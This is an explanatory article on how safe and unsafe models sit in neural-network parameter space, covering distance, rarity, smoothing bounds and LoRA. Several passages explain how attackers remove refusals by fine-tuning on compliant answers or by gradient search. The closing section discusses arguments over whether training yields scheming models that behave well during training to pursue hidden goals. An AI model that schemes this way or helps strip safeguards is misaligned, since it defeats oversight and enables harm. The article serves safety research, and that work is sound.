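# Local geometry of safe and unsafe regions in neural network parameter space

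## Models as points in parameter space

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. If each weight is a coordinate, one complete setting of the weights is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, which means millions for a small network and billions for a large language model. This space is the network's parameter space. Most points in it are useless models that output noise. A few are capable models that refuse to help with serious harm, and others are capable models that do help with it. The local geometry of safe and unsafe regions concerns how far a given safe model is from the nearest unsafe one, and what share of its neighbours are unsafe. An unsafe model can be very close even when only a tiny share of the neighbours are unsafe, and different arguments about AI safety depend on each measure.

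### Training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Training moves the point. A loss function L(θ) gives every weight setting θ a number for how badly the model predicts its training data, usually an average of the errors on single examples. The textbook training method is gradient descent, which Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, write in essence as

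θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here the gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, and η is a small step size. Thousands of these steps form a path from a random starting point to a region of low loss. The gradient reflects only what the loss measures, so safety influences the path only if it is represented in the training data or the loss.

Fine-tuning continues the training path from a finished model, using new data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove that behavior. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction BA, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. The matrix B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r,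 the rank, is small. In the language model GPT-3, where the relevant matrices have 12,288 rows and columns, the paper found that a rank of one or two can suffice. At rank two, A and B together hold 49,152 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model.

LoRA therefore explores a low-dimensional part of parameter space, which researchers loosely call the LoRA subspace, although the set of low-rank changes is curved. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) observes that many different pairs of factors represent the same fine-tuned weights. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged. Distance is therefore better measured by the change in the weights themselves, ΔW, than by changes in A and B. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures ΔW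 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### How researchers score safety

The unsafe set U contains all weight settings whose behaviour, as measured by a chosen test, crosses a stated threshold of harm. U therefore depends on both the test and the threshold. A stricter standard enlarges U, which can only bring the nearest unsafe point closer to a given model and raise the share of that model's neighbours that are unsafe.

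The most common test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave each model the first 80 harmful requests from a standard list, AdvBench, and searched the replies for phrases typical of a refusal. This keyword search is fast but makes mistakes in both directions. A base model without safety training sometimes repeated the safety instructions placed before the request, and the search counted this as a refusal. Very large random changes to the weights turned the replies into gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the text stayed fluent except at the largest changes, and that using a separate classifier model instead of keywords gave similar overall results.

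The refusal margin can be measured without generating text. It is the log-probability that the model gives to a refusal minus the log-probability that it gives to a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", averaged over harmful test prompts. A margin of 2 (in natural logarithms) means that, on a typical prompt, the refusal is about seven times as probable as the compliant opening. The margin changes gradually, whereas a pass-or-fail score can stay constant as the margin shrinks and then drop suddenly. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast across benchmarks, with pass-or-fail scores giving flat regions with steep edges and likelihood scores giving smooth slopes. The shape of a "safe region" therefore depends partly on the metric used to measure it.

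Both scores are narrow proxies for danger. A model that refuses all 80 requests might still deceive its users or sabotage their work, and a model that answers one of them badly may be harmless. Even for refusals alone, the result depends heavily on the test. LLaMA2-7B-chat answered about 0.2 per cent of the 520 plain AdvBench requests, but when Peng and colleagues tried six prompts that earlier attackers had crafted to break it, four succeeded. The same weights are therefore well inside the safe region under the first test and outside it under the second.

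### Distance and unsafe fraction

Once U is fixed, both questions have exact forms. Write θ for the safe model and δ for a change to its weights. The distance to the unsafe set is the length of the shortest change that reaches it:

dist(θ, U) = min { ‖δ‖ : θ + δ ∈ U }.

A distance claim is a statement about this number. The unsafe fraction at scale σ is a probability:

p(σ) = Pr[ θ + δ ∈ U ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

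The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A rarity claim is about the fraction of models with a given property, either in this neighbourhood or in another stated population.

A model can be farther from its nearest unsafe point than another model and still be more likely to become unsafe under random noise. In a two-dimensional example, the safe model is at the origin and the unsafe set is a thin spike, one degree wide, that points at the model and stops 0.1 units short of it. Noise with σ = 1 lands in the spike about 0.28 per cent of the time, because nearly every direction misses it. If the unsafe set is instead everything beyond a straight line at distance 2, it is twenty times farther away, but the noise lands in it 2.3 per cent of the time, about eight times as often. The contrast is much greater in a space with billions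 of dimensions.

If no unsafe model lies within radius r of a given model, then the unsafe fraction of any neighbourhood inside that radius is zero. But a negligible unsafe fraction does not rule out an unsafe model within r, because unsafe regions can be arbitrarily thin.

Research on the "sharpness" of trained networks, meaning how steeply the loss rises around them, already uses measures similar to both quantities. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines average-case sharpness as the expected rise in loss under Gaussian noise, and worst-case sharpness as the largest rise within a given radius. Near a minimum of the loss, the average depends on the sum of the curvatures over all directions, while the worst case depends on the single most curved direction. A surface that is flat in a billion directions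 and steep in one therefore has low average-case sharpness but high worst-case sharpness.

Random draws, or undirected search, estimate the fraction of models that are unsafe. Directed search follows a signal, such as a gradient towards the unwanted behaviour, and any unsafe model it finds puts an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. A failed search proves little, because a better one might have succeeded.

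### Choices that change the numbers

Neither number means much unless we know how the experimenter measured length. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Another is the maximum norm, the largest change to any one weight. In a model with seven billion weights, moving every weight by 0.001 has a maximum norm of 0.001 and a Euclidean norm of about 84. Moving a single weight by 1 has a norm of 1 by either measure. The first change is larger under the Euclidean norm and the second is larger under the maximum norm, so which unsafe model is nearest can depend on the choice of norm.

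Changing the noise scale can also reverse a comparison between two regions. In the plane, more draws land in the wall than in the spike at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.05 about four draws in ten thousand still land in the spike and practically none land in the wall.

Random and directed changes must have equal length to be compared. Noise of scale σ on d weights has a typical length of about σ√d, and Chen and colleagues therefore matched the length of their worst-case changes to that of their random ones. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) instead plots random directions at length 0.5 and adversarial ones at 0.025, to zoom in on the latter. A reader who overlooks this factor of twenty will underestimate how steep the adversarial directions are.

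The length of ΔW is also a weak indicator of harm by itself. Bao and colleagues tried to use it alone to distinguish models after harmful fine-tuning from models after harmless fine-tuning. Across four test settings, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked harmful model scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. A score based on the direction of ΔW reached at least 0.91 in every setting.

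The choice of which weights may move also matters. If distance is measured in ΔW, restricting changes to the LoRA subspace can lengthen the shortest route to U but never shorten it, because the restriction only removes candidates. The unsafe fraction may rise or fall. Noise in LoRA's factors also scales differently from noise in the weights. If A and B both start at zero and receive noise of scale σ, the change to the weights is a product of two noise matrices, so doubling σ quadruples the change. Values of σ from LoRA experiments are therefore not comparable with those from experiments on all weights.

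Finally, experimenters can measure the fraction of unsafe models among all perturbed models, or only among those whose loss stays in a loss band, a narrow interval around the original value. The restriction helps because strong noise can ruin a model's language along with its refusals, and a model that produces gibberish can't help anyone do harm.

### Rescaling and layer normalisation

A deeper difficulty is that many points in parameter space are the same model. Take a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and between them the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

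f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x).

For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplying W₁ by α and dividing W₂ by α therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this fact to show that several popular measures of flatness can take almost any value for the same function.

The simplest example is a network with one weight per layer, f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose the input x = 1 stands for a harmful request, the output is the strength of the refusal, and any output below 0.5 is unsafe. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, and both refuse the request with strength 1.

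| Setting (w₁, w₂) | Distance to the unsafe set | Unsafe fraction at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.41 | below one in a trillion |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.05 | about 16 per cent |

These two models give the same outputs, yet one looks extremely robust and the other fragile. In the second setting, a change of 0.05 halves the tiny weight w₂. Dinh and colleagues prove more generally that shrinking the first layer enough can bring an equivalent network arbitrarily close to a point where that layer is zero and the output is constant. Rescaling also multiplies the volume of a region by α raised to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. The region of nearly constant loss around every non-trivial minimum has infinite volume. "The share of parameter space that is unsafe" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies a probability distribution over the weights.

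The usual remedy is to scale the noise to the weights. Peng and colleagues draw a random direction d and adjust its part in each layer i to the length of that layer's weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.

A step of 0.1 along d̂ then changes every layer by 10 per cent of its own length. In the one-weight example, noise proportional to each weight gives both settings the same unsafe fraction, as it should. Researchers call such changes layer-normalised. The method comes from filter normalisation, described in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017), which applies the same rule separately to the weights feeding each neuron. The paper's experiments with image classifiers show that the problem arises in practice. Without normalisation, networks trained on large batches of data looked sharper than networks trained on small ones, but a penalty on large weights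 reversed the order by changing the size of the weights. With normalisation, the large-batch networks were sharper, though not dramatically.

Layer normalisation only partly solves the problem, because one can also rescale a single ReLU neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), such rescaling can still alter flatness measures after a layer-level fix. Andriushchenko and colleagues scale the noise on each weight by that weight's size, which cancels all multiplicative rescalings of this kind. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a further symmetry that mixes weights with one another, which this scaling does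 not cancel. Their attention layers multiply two weight matrices together, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the output unchanged, as Zhao, Walters and Yu describe in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

How much this matters varies from case to case. For one image classifier, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports an average step length of about 33.1 under layer-wise normalisation and 21.5 under filter-wise normalisation. The same nominal step is therefore about a third shorter under filter-wise normalisation, which makes the landscape look flatter. However, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which is distinct from the similarly titled earlier paper by Dinh and colleagues, reports conclusions that mostly hold with or without filter normalisation. The risk is greatest when ranking two separately trained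 models by distance or unsafe fraction, because their weights may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Comparing random and directed changes of equal length around a single model is safer, because both use the same coordinates.

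## Why unsafe models can be near and rare at once

An unsafe model can be very close even when random sampling almost never finds one. This can happen even when the boundary of the unsafe set is flat, a case where both the distance and the unsafe fraction have exact formulas. A flat boundary is also the natural first approximation. Suppose a model counts as unsafe once its refusal margin M drops below zero. A small parameter change δ makes the margin roughly M + g·δ, where g is the gradient of M. Under this approximation, the unsafe models fill the half-space beyond a flat boundary at distance h = M/‖g‖ from the original model.

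### A flat boundary

Let v be the direction of length one that points from θ straight at the boundary. The unsafe set U then contains every model θ + δ with v·δ ≥ h, and the shortest route to it has length h. A random change drawn from N(0, σ²I) enters U only if its component along v reaches h. That component is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. The squares of the weights add up to one, so the sum is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and

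p = Pr[ v·δ ≥ h ] = Φ(−h/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The number of dimensions d does not appear in this formula.

It does appear in the typical step length, σ√d, and when d is large nearly every step has almost exactly that length. A random step is therefore long overall but short along any direction fixed in advance. (The squared share of its length along v follows a Beta distribution with mean 1/d.)

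Suppose a LoRA adapter has d = 6,815,744 trained weights, a realistic number, and each is perturbed by independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.011. The random steps are about 28.7 long, with a standard deviation below 0.01. If an unsafe half-space begins 0.1 away in the direction v, its boundary is 9.09 standard deviations away along v, and a random step lands in it about 5 times in 10²⁰. At a million models tested per second, the first hit would take more than 600,000 years on average. Someone who knew v could reach the half-space with a single step 287 times shorter than a typical random one.

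The unsafe fraction also changes far more than the distance to the boundary. Moving the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the fraction from 5 in 10²⁰ to about 4 in 10⁷⁴, and a drop in the fraction from one in a billion to one in 10²⁰ corresponds to moving the boundary only from 0.066 to 0.102. Extreme rarity is therefore weak evidence of distance, even here, where one number determines the other.

### Shapes that break the link

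Without some assumption about the shape of the unsafe region, the distance to the nearest unsafe model and the share of nearby models that are unsafe do not determine each other. Suppose the unsafe region is a cone whose tip touches θ, so that unsafe models lie arbitrarily close, and that it contains every direction within 45 degrees of v. Such a cone would cover a quarter of all directions in the plane, but it covers less than one part in 10^1,000,000 in 6,815,744 dimensions. This share is the same for every σ because a cone looks the same at every scale.

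Unsafe models can also be far away and common. Let U be the set of all models at least 14.4 from θ, which is half the length of a typical draw. The nearest unsafe model is then 144 times as far away as in the half-space example, but practically every draw is unsafe because practically every draw is about 28.7 long.

If either the unsafe set U or the safe set is convex, the distance h bounds p in one direction. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If U is convex, as in the spike example, it lies entirely behind the flat boundary that touches it at its nearest point, so p is at most Φ(−h/σ). If the safe set is convex instead, as in the shell example, everything behind that flat boundary is unsafe, so p is at least Φ(−h/σ). Neither assumption is plausible for the whole parameter space of a neural network, because the midpoint between two equivalent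 weight settings usually gives a different function. Either might still hold approximately in a small neighbourhood.

### What a small unsafe fraction implies

One result needs no assumption about shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a relative of the old fact that, among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. For a Gaussian distribution the half-space takes the place of the circle: of all sets with probability p, it has the fewest points in its immediate surroundings. Write U_r for the set of all models within distance r of an unsafe one. Then

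Pr[ θ + δ ∈ U_r ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ),

with equality if U is a half-space. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the inequality to bound the median distance from noisy images to a classifier's errors. To cover all but a share ε of the draws, set the right-hand side to 1 − ε and solve for r:

r = σ [ Φ⁻¹(1−p) + Φ⁻¹(1−ε) ].

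With p = 10⁻⁹, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.011, the terms in the bracket are 6.00 and 2.33, and r is about 0.09. So if one sampled model in a billion is unsafe, at least 99 per cent of sampled models are within about 0.09 of an unsafe one, whereas two typical sampled models are about 40 apart.

This result applies to the sampled models and does not prove that unsafe models are close to θ. θ can be an exception because it lies at the centre of the cloud, where practically no draws land. For example, suppose the unsafe region is a half-space with p = 10⁻⁹, and then relabel every model within 14.4 of θ as safe. This removes almost no probability from the unsafe region, because almost no draws land that close to θ. Nearly all sampled models still have an unsafe neighbour within 0.09, but the nearest unsafe model to θ is now 14.4 away.

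The bound also weakens when p is extremely small. For the blunt spike it gives a radius of about 24, nearly the length of a random step. Sampling cannot distinguish a p this small from a larger but still small one. A billion draws without an unsafe model would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that p is below about three in a billion. If p were just under that limit, nearly every draw would have an unsafe model close to it.

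### What the noise-averaged score guarantees

Randomised smoothing works in the other direction, from good average behaviour to a guarantee about every shift of a given length. Let S(θ) be a safety score between 0 and 1, and let G(θ) be its average over noisy copies θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I). For any shift Δ, whatever its direction,

G(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ ).

Moving the model by Δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by Δ, and the overlap between the old and new clouds depends only on ‖Δ‖/σ. For a fixed amount of failure in the old cloud, the new cloud contains the most failure when the failures fill a half-space facing Δ. The formula gives the score that remains in that case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the result for image classifiers and shows that it cannot be improved without knowing more about the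 classifier than its noise-averaged behaviour.

Chen and colleagues applied the same mathematics to the weights of language models. In their definition a model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if noise of scale σ lowers its average score by at most a small amount τ:

S(θ) − G(θ) ≤ τ.

Let fine-tuning move the weights from θ to θ′. The damage then splits into two parts:

S(θ) − G(θ′) = [ S(θ) − G(θ) ] + [ G(θ) − G(θ′) ].

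The basin limits the left bracket to τ, and smoothing limits the right bracket by an amount that depends on the length of θ′ − θ. A simpler but looser limit on the right bracket is ‖θ′ − θ‖/(σ√(2π)). The bound does not depend on the training data or training method, so it covers a deliberate attack as well as a harmless update. If the noise-averaged score stays the same, doubling σ doubles the length of change the bound allows.

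In practice that length is tiny. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, Chen and colleagues take σ = 0.003 and a noise-averaged safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. The formula then guarantees that the average stays above one half for shifts of up to 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.004, although their table gives a guaranteed radius of 0.01. An appendix instead gives σ as 0.03 for the same calculation, but even that yields a radius of only about 0.04. Every fine-tuned model they measured had moved farther. The shortest move was 0.071, from training on AdvBench at a very low learning rate. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14 depending on the learning rate, and an official update of the model moved them by 152.

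Chen and colleagues nevertheless place these models inside the basin, because they compare the distances with 251, the typical length of a random step at σ = 0.003. Random changes of that length are mostly harmless, but the guarantee for changes in any direction stops at a length some 25,000 times shorter. They argue that the bound has to allow for the worst direction, which ordinary fine-tuning does not follow. That is reasonable, but experiments must still settle whether ordinary fine-tuning is safe.

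A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers G, the score of a model that receives fresh noise, and not the fine-tuned weights themselves. Those weights can fail every test while most of their noisy copies pass. Someone who has fine-tuned a stolen model to remove its refusals has no reason to add noise before using it. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences for classifiers, likewise describes certification as applying to a smoothed classifier built from the original one. For a pass-or-fail score, G is one minus the unsafe fraction, so the theorem turns a bound on how common unsafe models are around θ into a weaker bound around its neighbours. With p = 10⁻⁹ and σ = 0.011, for example, a shift of 0.066 could raise the unsafe fraction to one half. The theorem does not give a minimum distance from θ to an unsafe model.

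Chen and colleagues propose drawing the noise once instead of averaging over many copies, citing a theorem that a single draw rarely scores far below the average. The theorem requires a limit on how fast the score S can change with the weights, and a pass-or-fail benchmark has no such limit because its score jumps between values. A cruder argument still shows that if the average score is 0.99, at most 2 per cent of draws can score one half or less.

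The theory also suggests widening the basin during training by adding noise to the weights at every step. Chen and colleagues tried this with σ = 0.01 on a model of 127 million weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised its loss on the original kind of text from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 for a model trained in the usual way. The experiment tested general language ability but not refusals.

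### The precedent in adversarial inputs

Most of this mathematics comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker slightly alters to make a classifier fail. Image classifiers tolerate a lot of random noise, but a carefully chosen change too small to see can make them mistake one object for another. In that setting, θ corresponds to an image and U to the set of images the classifier gets wrong.

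Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary is flat enough, the distance to it along a random direction in d dimensions is typically about √d times the distance to its nearest point. If an attacker can search freely within a random m-dimensional subspace, the distance is about √(d/m) times the minimum, which is ten times the minimum when m is one per cent of d. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for Gaussian noise.

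The subspace result may explain why fine-tuning a small share of the weights can be so effective. By the same formula, a directed search in a random subspace of 6.8 million dimensions, out of seven billion, would have to travel only about 32 times the shortest distance. The LoRA subspace is neither random nor flat, so this is a rough guide at best.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) measured the rarity and distance of errors separately in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a gradient search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points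 on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The paper also proves that, for any model with a fixed error rate on such a sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, however the errors are arranged.

Ford and colleagues then tested whether real image classifiers behave as if their boundaries were flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient search could find. For most images, the result was close to what a flat boundary predicts. In a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, a 1 per cent error rate at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23, while the noisy copies are 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. For seven billion weights, the same error rate would give a ratio of about 36,000.

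They also found an exception in a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes. It was more robust than an ordinary classifier to those changes but less robust to random noise. Under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it got 78.2 per cent of digits right, compared with 96.9 per cent for the ordinary classifier.

Researchers still dispute how much of this geometry carries over to realistic problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere results as a warning and concludes that they probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves, because real images may have much more structure than points on a sphere. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the isoperimetric arguments start from a nonzero error rate, but on some problems even a classifier with no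 ordinary errors has adversarial examples.

Replacing inputs with weights changes the problem in three ways besides the number of dimensions. First, noisy images occur in use, so a theorem about most noisy images has practical meaning, but nobody deploys a random sample of perturbed language models. The deployed model is the one at the centre, and the isoperimetric bound gives no information about that point. Second, pixels have a fixed scale, whereas rescaling can change the distances between weight settings without changing what the models do. Third, a change to the weights can affect the answer to every prompt, while a change to one image affects only one prediction.

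Smoothing is also easier to apply to inputs than to weights. The operator of an image classifier can run it on many noisy copies of each image and take a majority vote. Using this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, against any change of length less than 0.5. To smooth over weights, the operator would have to run many perturbed copies of the whole model, and could not force an attacker who has the weights to do the same.

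A language model's first layer stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) as part of its weights, so swapping one token for another in a prompt has the same effect as changing the first token's vector to match the second's. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their guarantee about weight changes to small changes in prompts. The extended guarantee covers swaps between tokens with almost identical vectors, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, but they acknowledge that only a small fraction of substitutions are this minor.

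### Where the flat boundary misleads

The half-space example has one unsafe direction, no curvature and the same noise in every weight. Changing any of these can alter the unsafe fraction by many orders of magnitude without changing the distance to the nearest unsafe model. In every row below, that distance is 0.1, and d and σ are as before unless the row specifies different noise.

| Unsafe set | Unsafe fraction |
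|---|---|
| One half-space | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| A half-space in both directions along every weight axis | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Everything outside a ball of radius 2,000 that contains θ | practically 1 |
| Everything inside a ball of radius 2,000 that lies beside θ | about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ |
| One half-space, with doubled noise in the weights that lead to it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One half-space, with halved noise in those weights | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |

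If there are many separate unsafe directions, their probabilities roughly add up. Nearly 14 million half-spaces, two per weight axis, make the unsafe fraction nearly 14 million times as large as it would be with a single half-space. But a boundary can be wrong in many directions without producing many errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on the two spheres. Its boundary was an ellipsoid that they could write down exactly. The boundary was in the wrong place along 325 of the 500 axes, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, because a random point has components along all the axes and the boundary's mistakes in one direction offset those in another.

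Curvature has the largest effect. A ball of radius 2,000 has a radius about 70 times the length of a random step, so its surface is almost flat at the scale of the step. But a step of length L along the tangent to a surface with radius of curvature R ends about L²/(2R) away from that surface. Here this is 28.7²/4,000, or about 0.21, which is twice the gap between θ and the boundary. Nearly every random step therefore crosses the boundary if it curves around θ, but if it curves the other way, a step has to move an extra 0.21 directly toward the boundary to cross it.

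The same effect appears in the refusal margin once its second derivatives are included. Random noise changes the average margin by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures over all directions, so slight curvatures in millions of directions can together matter more than one steep slope. Fawzi and colleagues therefore had to limit curvature in their theorem. For a search in a random subspace, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction (m = 1) and a boundary 0.1 away, the radius must be more than three million.

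Unequal noise matters because experimenters often scale it to the size of each layer's weights. If weight i receives noise of scale σᵢ, the flat-boundary formula becomes

p = Φ(−h/s), with s² = Σ vᵢ²σᵢ².

Noise moves the model toward the nearest unsafe model only by changing the weights that differ along v, the direction between the two. Layer-normalised noise is scaled to the size of each layer's weights. If v lies mainly in a layer with small weights, this noise will seldom reach the boundary, but it will do so much more often if that layer's weights are large, even though the nearest unsafe model is equally far away in both cases.

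## Safety arguments from distance and from rarity

A nearby but rare unsafe model matters only if something is likely to move the weights there. Someone who wants that model will search for it, whereas a hardware fault changes weights at random. Training follows a signal that may lead towards the unsafe set or away from it. Safety arguments about these cases need different numbers, and using the wrong one can make a decision look safer or more dangerous than it is.

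### Deliberate search

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them in any way. A developer who only sells fine-tuning access keeps more control, because the customer supplies the data but the developer runs the training. In both cases, some users may want an unsafe model, and they usually have a training signal that leads toward one. To remove refusals, for example, an attacker can write compliant answers to harmful requests and train on them, as experiments on harmful fine-tuning do. A safety argument for either kind of access therefore has to show that the nearest unsafe model is far away, or that reaching it takes more resources than an attacker has.

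A rarity claim can't show that the unsafe region is far away or hard for an attacker to reach. In the half-space example, where about 5 random changes in 10²⁰ are unsafe, a developer could test a billion perturbed copies, find no unsafe ones and conclude that release is safe. An attacker who follows the gradient would reach the unsafe region in a hundred steps of length 0.001.

The difficulty of an attack depends on more than distance. An attacker can use gradients only to train behaviour that they can demonstrate or score. Refusals are easy to score, but an attacker who wants to teach a model dangerous knowledge it never learned must first obtain that knowledge as training data, even if the route through parameter space is short. If the attacker fine-tunes the model through the developer's service, the developer can also screen the data, limit the number of steps and test the result. The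 relevant distance is then the length of the shortest route that these restrictions allow.

### Random faults

Memory errors and damaged storage change weights without regard to safety, so the operator needs to know the unsafe fraction. Suppose a company runs a million copies of the model in the half-space example, and each copy receives fresh noise with σ = 0.011 once a day. Of the 365 million draws in a year, the expected number that are unsafe is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An unsafe model still exists nearby, but this noise would almost never produce one, so the operator has little reason to guard against it.

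The noise used to estimate the unsafe fraction has to resemble the real faults. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. Such a change will more often ruin the model's output than make it harmful, but an unsafe fraction measured with Gaussian noise doesn't estimate how often either happens. Rounding the weights to save memory (quantisation) moves every copy to the same new point rather than to a random one, so the operator can test that point. If an attacker can choose which bits flip, they can search deliberately for unsafe weights, so distance matters again.

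### What training produces

A forecast of what training will produce needs two numbers. Let p be the unsafe fraction of a loss band when the weights come from the random distribution used to initialise training, and let E be the enrichment, the factor by which training raises that fraction. Then

Pr[ training ends at an unsafe model ] = E · p.

If p is one in a billion and E is 1, the danger is negligible. If E is 10⁸, training produces an unsafe model one time in ten. The only mathematical limit on E is 1/p, so a smaller p allows a larger E. E can also be below 1, which developers hope to achieve through safety training. Anyone who infers a safe outcome from rarity alone is assuming that E is close to 1, or at least far below 1/p. A theorem by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues about a proposed system called the Scientist AI is an argument of this kind.

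Distance is also a poor guide to where training will end up. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers with an extra reward for mistakes on held-out images. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Belrose and Pope report that these networks are usually quite close to the good ones in parameter space, though their illustration is a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances, so it can't show how close. Ordinary training passed among the poisoned networks but still ended at a network with 98.5 per cent test accuracy. A bad model near the path of training is evidence of danger only if something in the training signal favours it.

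### Do schemers outnumber honest models?

According to the best-known argument about how common dangerous models are, schemers outnumber safe models. Schemers are models that behave well in training to protect other goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates about a 25 per cent chance that baseline machine-learning methods would produce scheming if developers used them to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

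In the strict version of the argument, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, and, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more compelling. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and earn high reward, and without some reason why training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight.

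Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a related case in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Because researchers understand the biases of training poorly, Hubinger assessed how likely deception was in two separate scenarios. Training reaches much the same model by any route when path dependence is low, while the route strongly affects the result when it is high. Counting finished models is more informative in the low-dependence scenario, because with high dependence training may never reach a given kind of model, even if there are many models of that kind.

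Belrose and Pope answer the strict argument with a parody, which wrongly concludes that training should produce networks that overfit (memorise their training examples and fail on new ones). In the parody, a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new data, so there are "more" overfitting networks. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. Real networks trained on this task generalise, even though very few of the functions that fit the training examples do. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training examples. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these get more than half of the other problems right, but it was too small for standard software to compute. A direct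 approximation puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should be given equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and they see no reason to divide them by goals. In their view, a "goal" is a description that people apply to patterns of behaviour, and networks are unlikely to contain a separate slot that training fills with a goal. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

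*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is undefined until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle.

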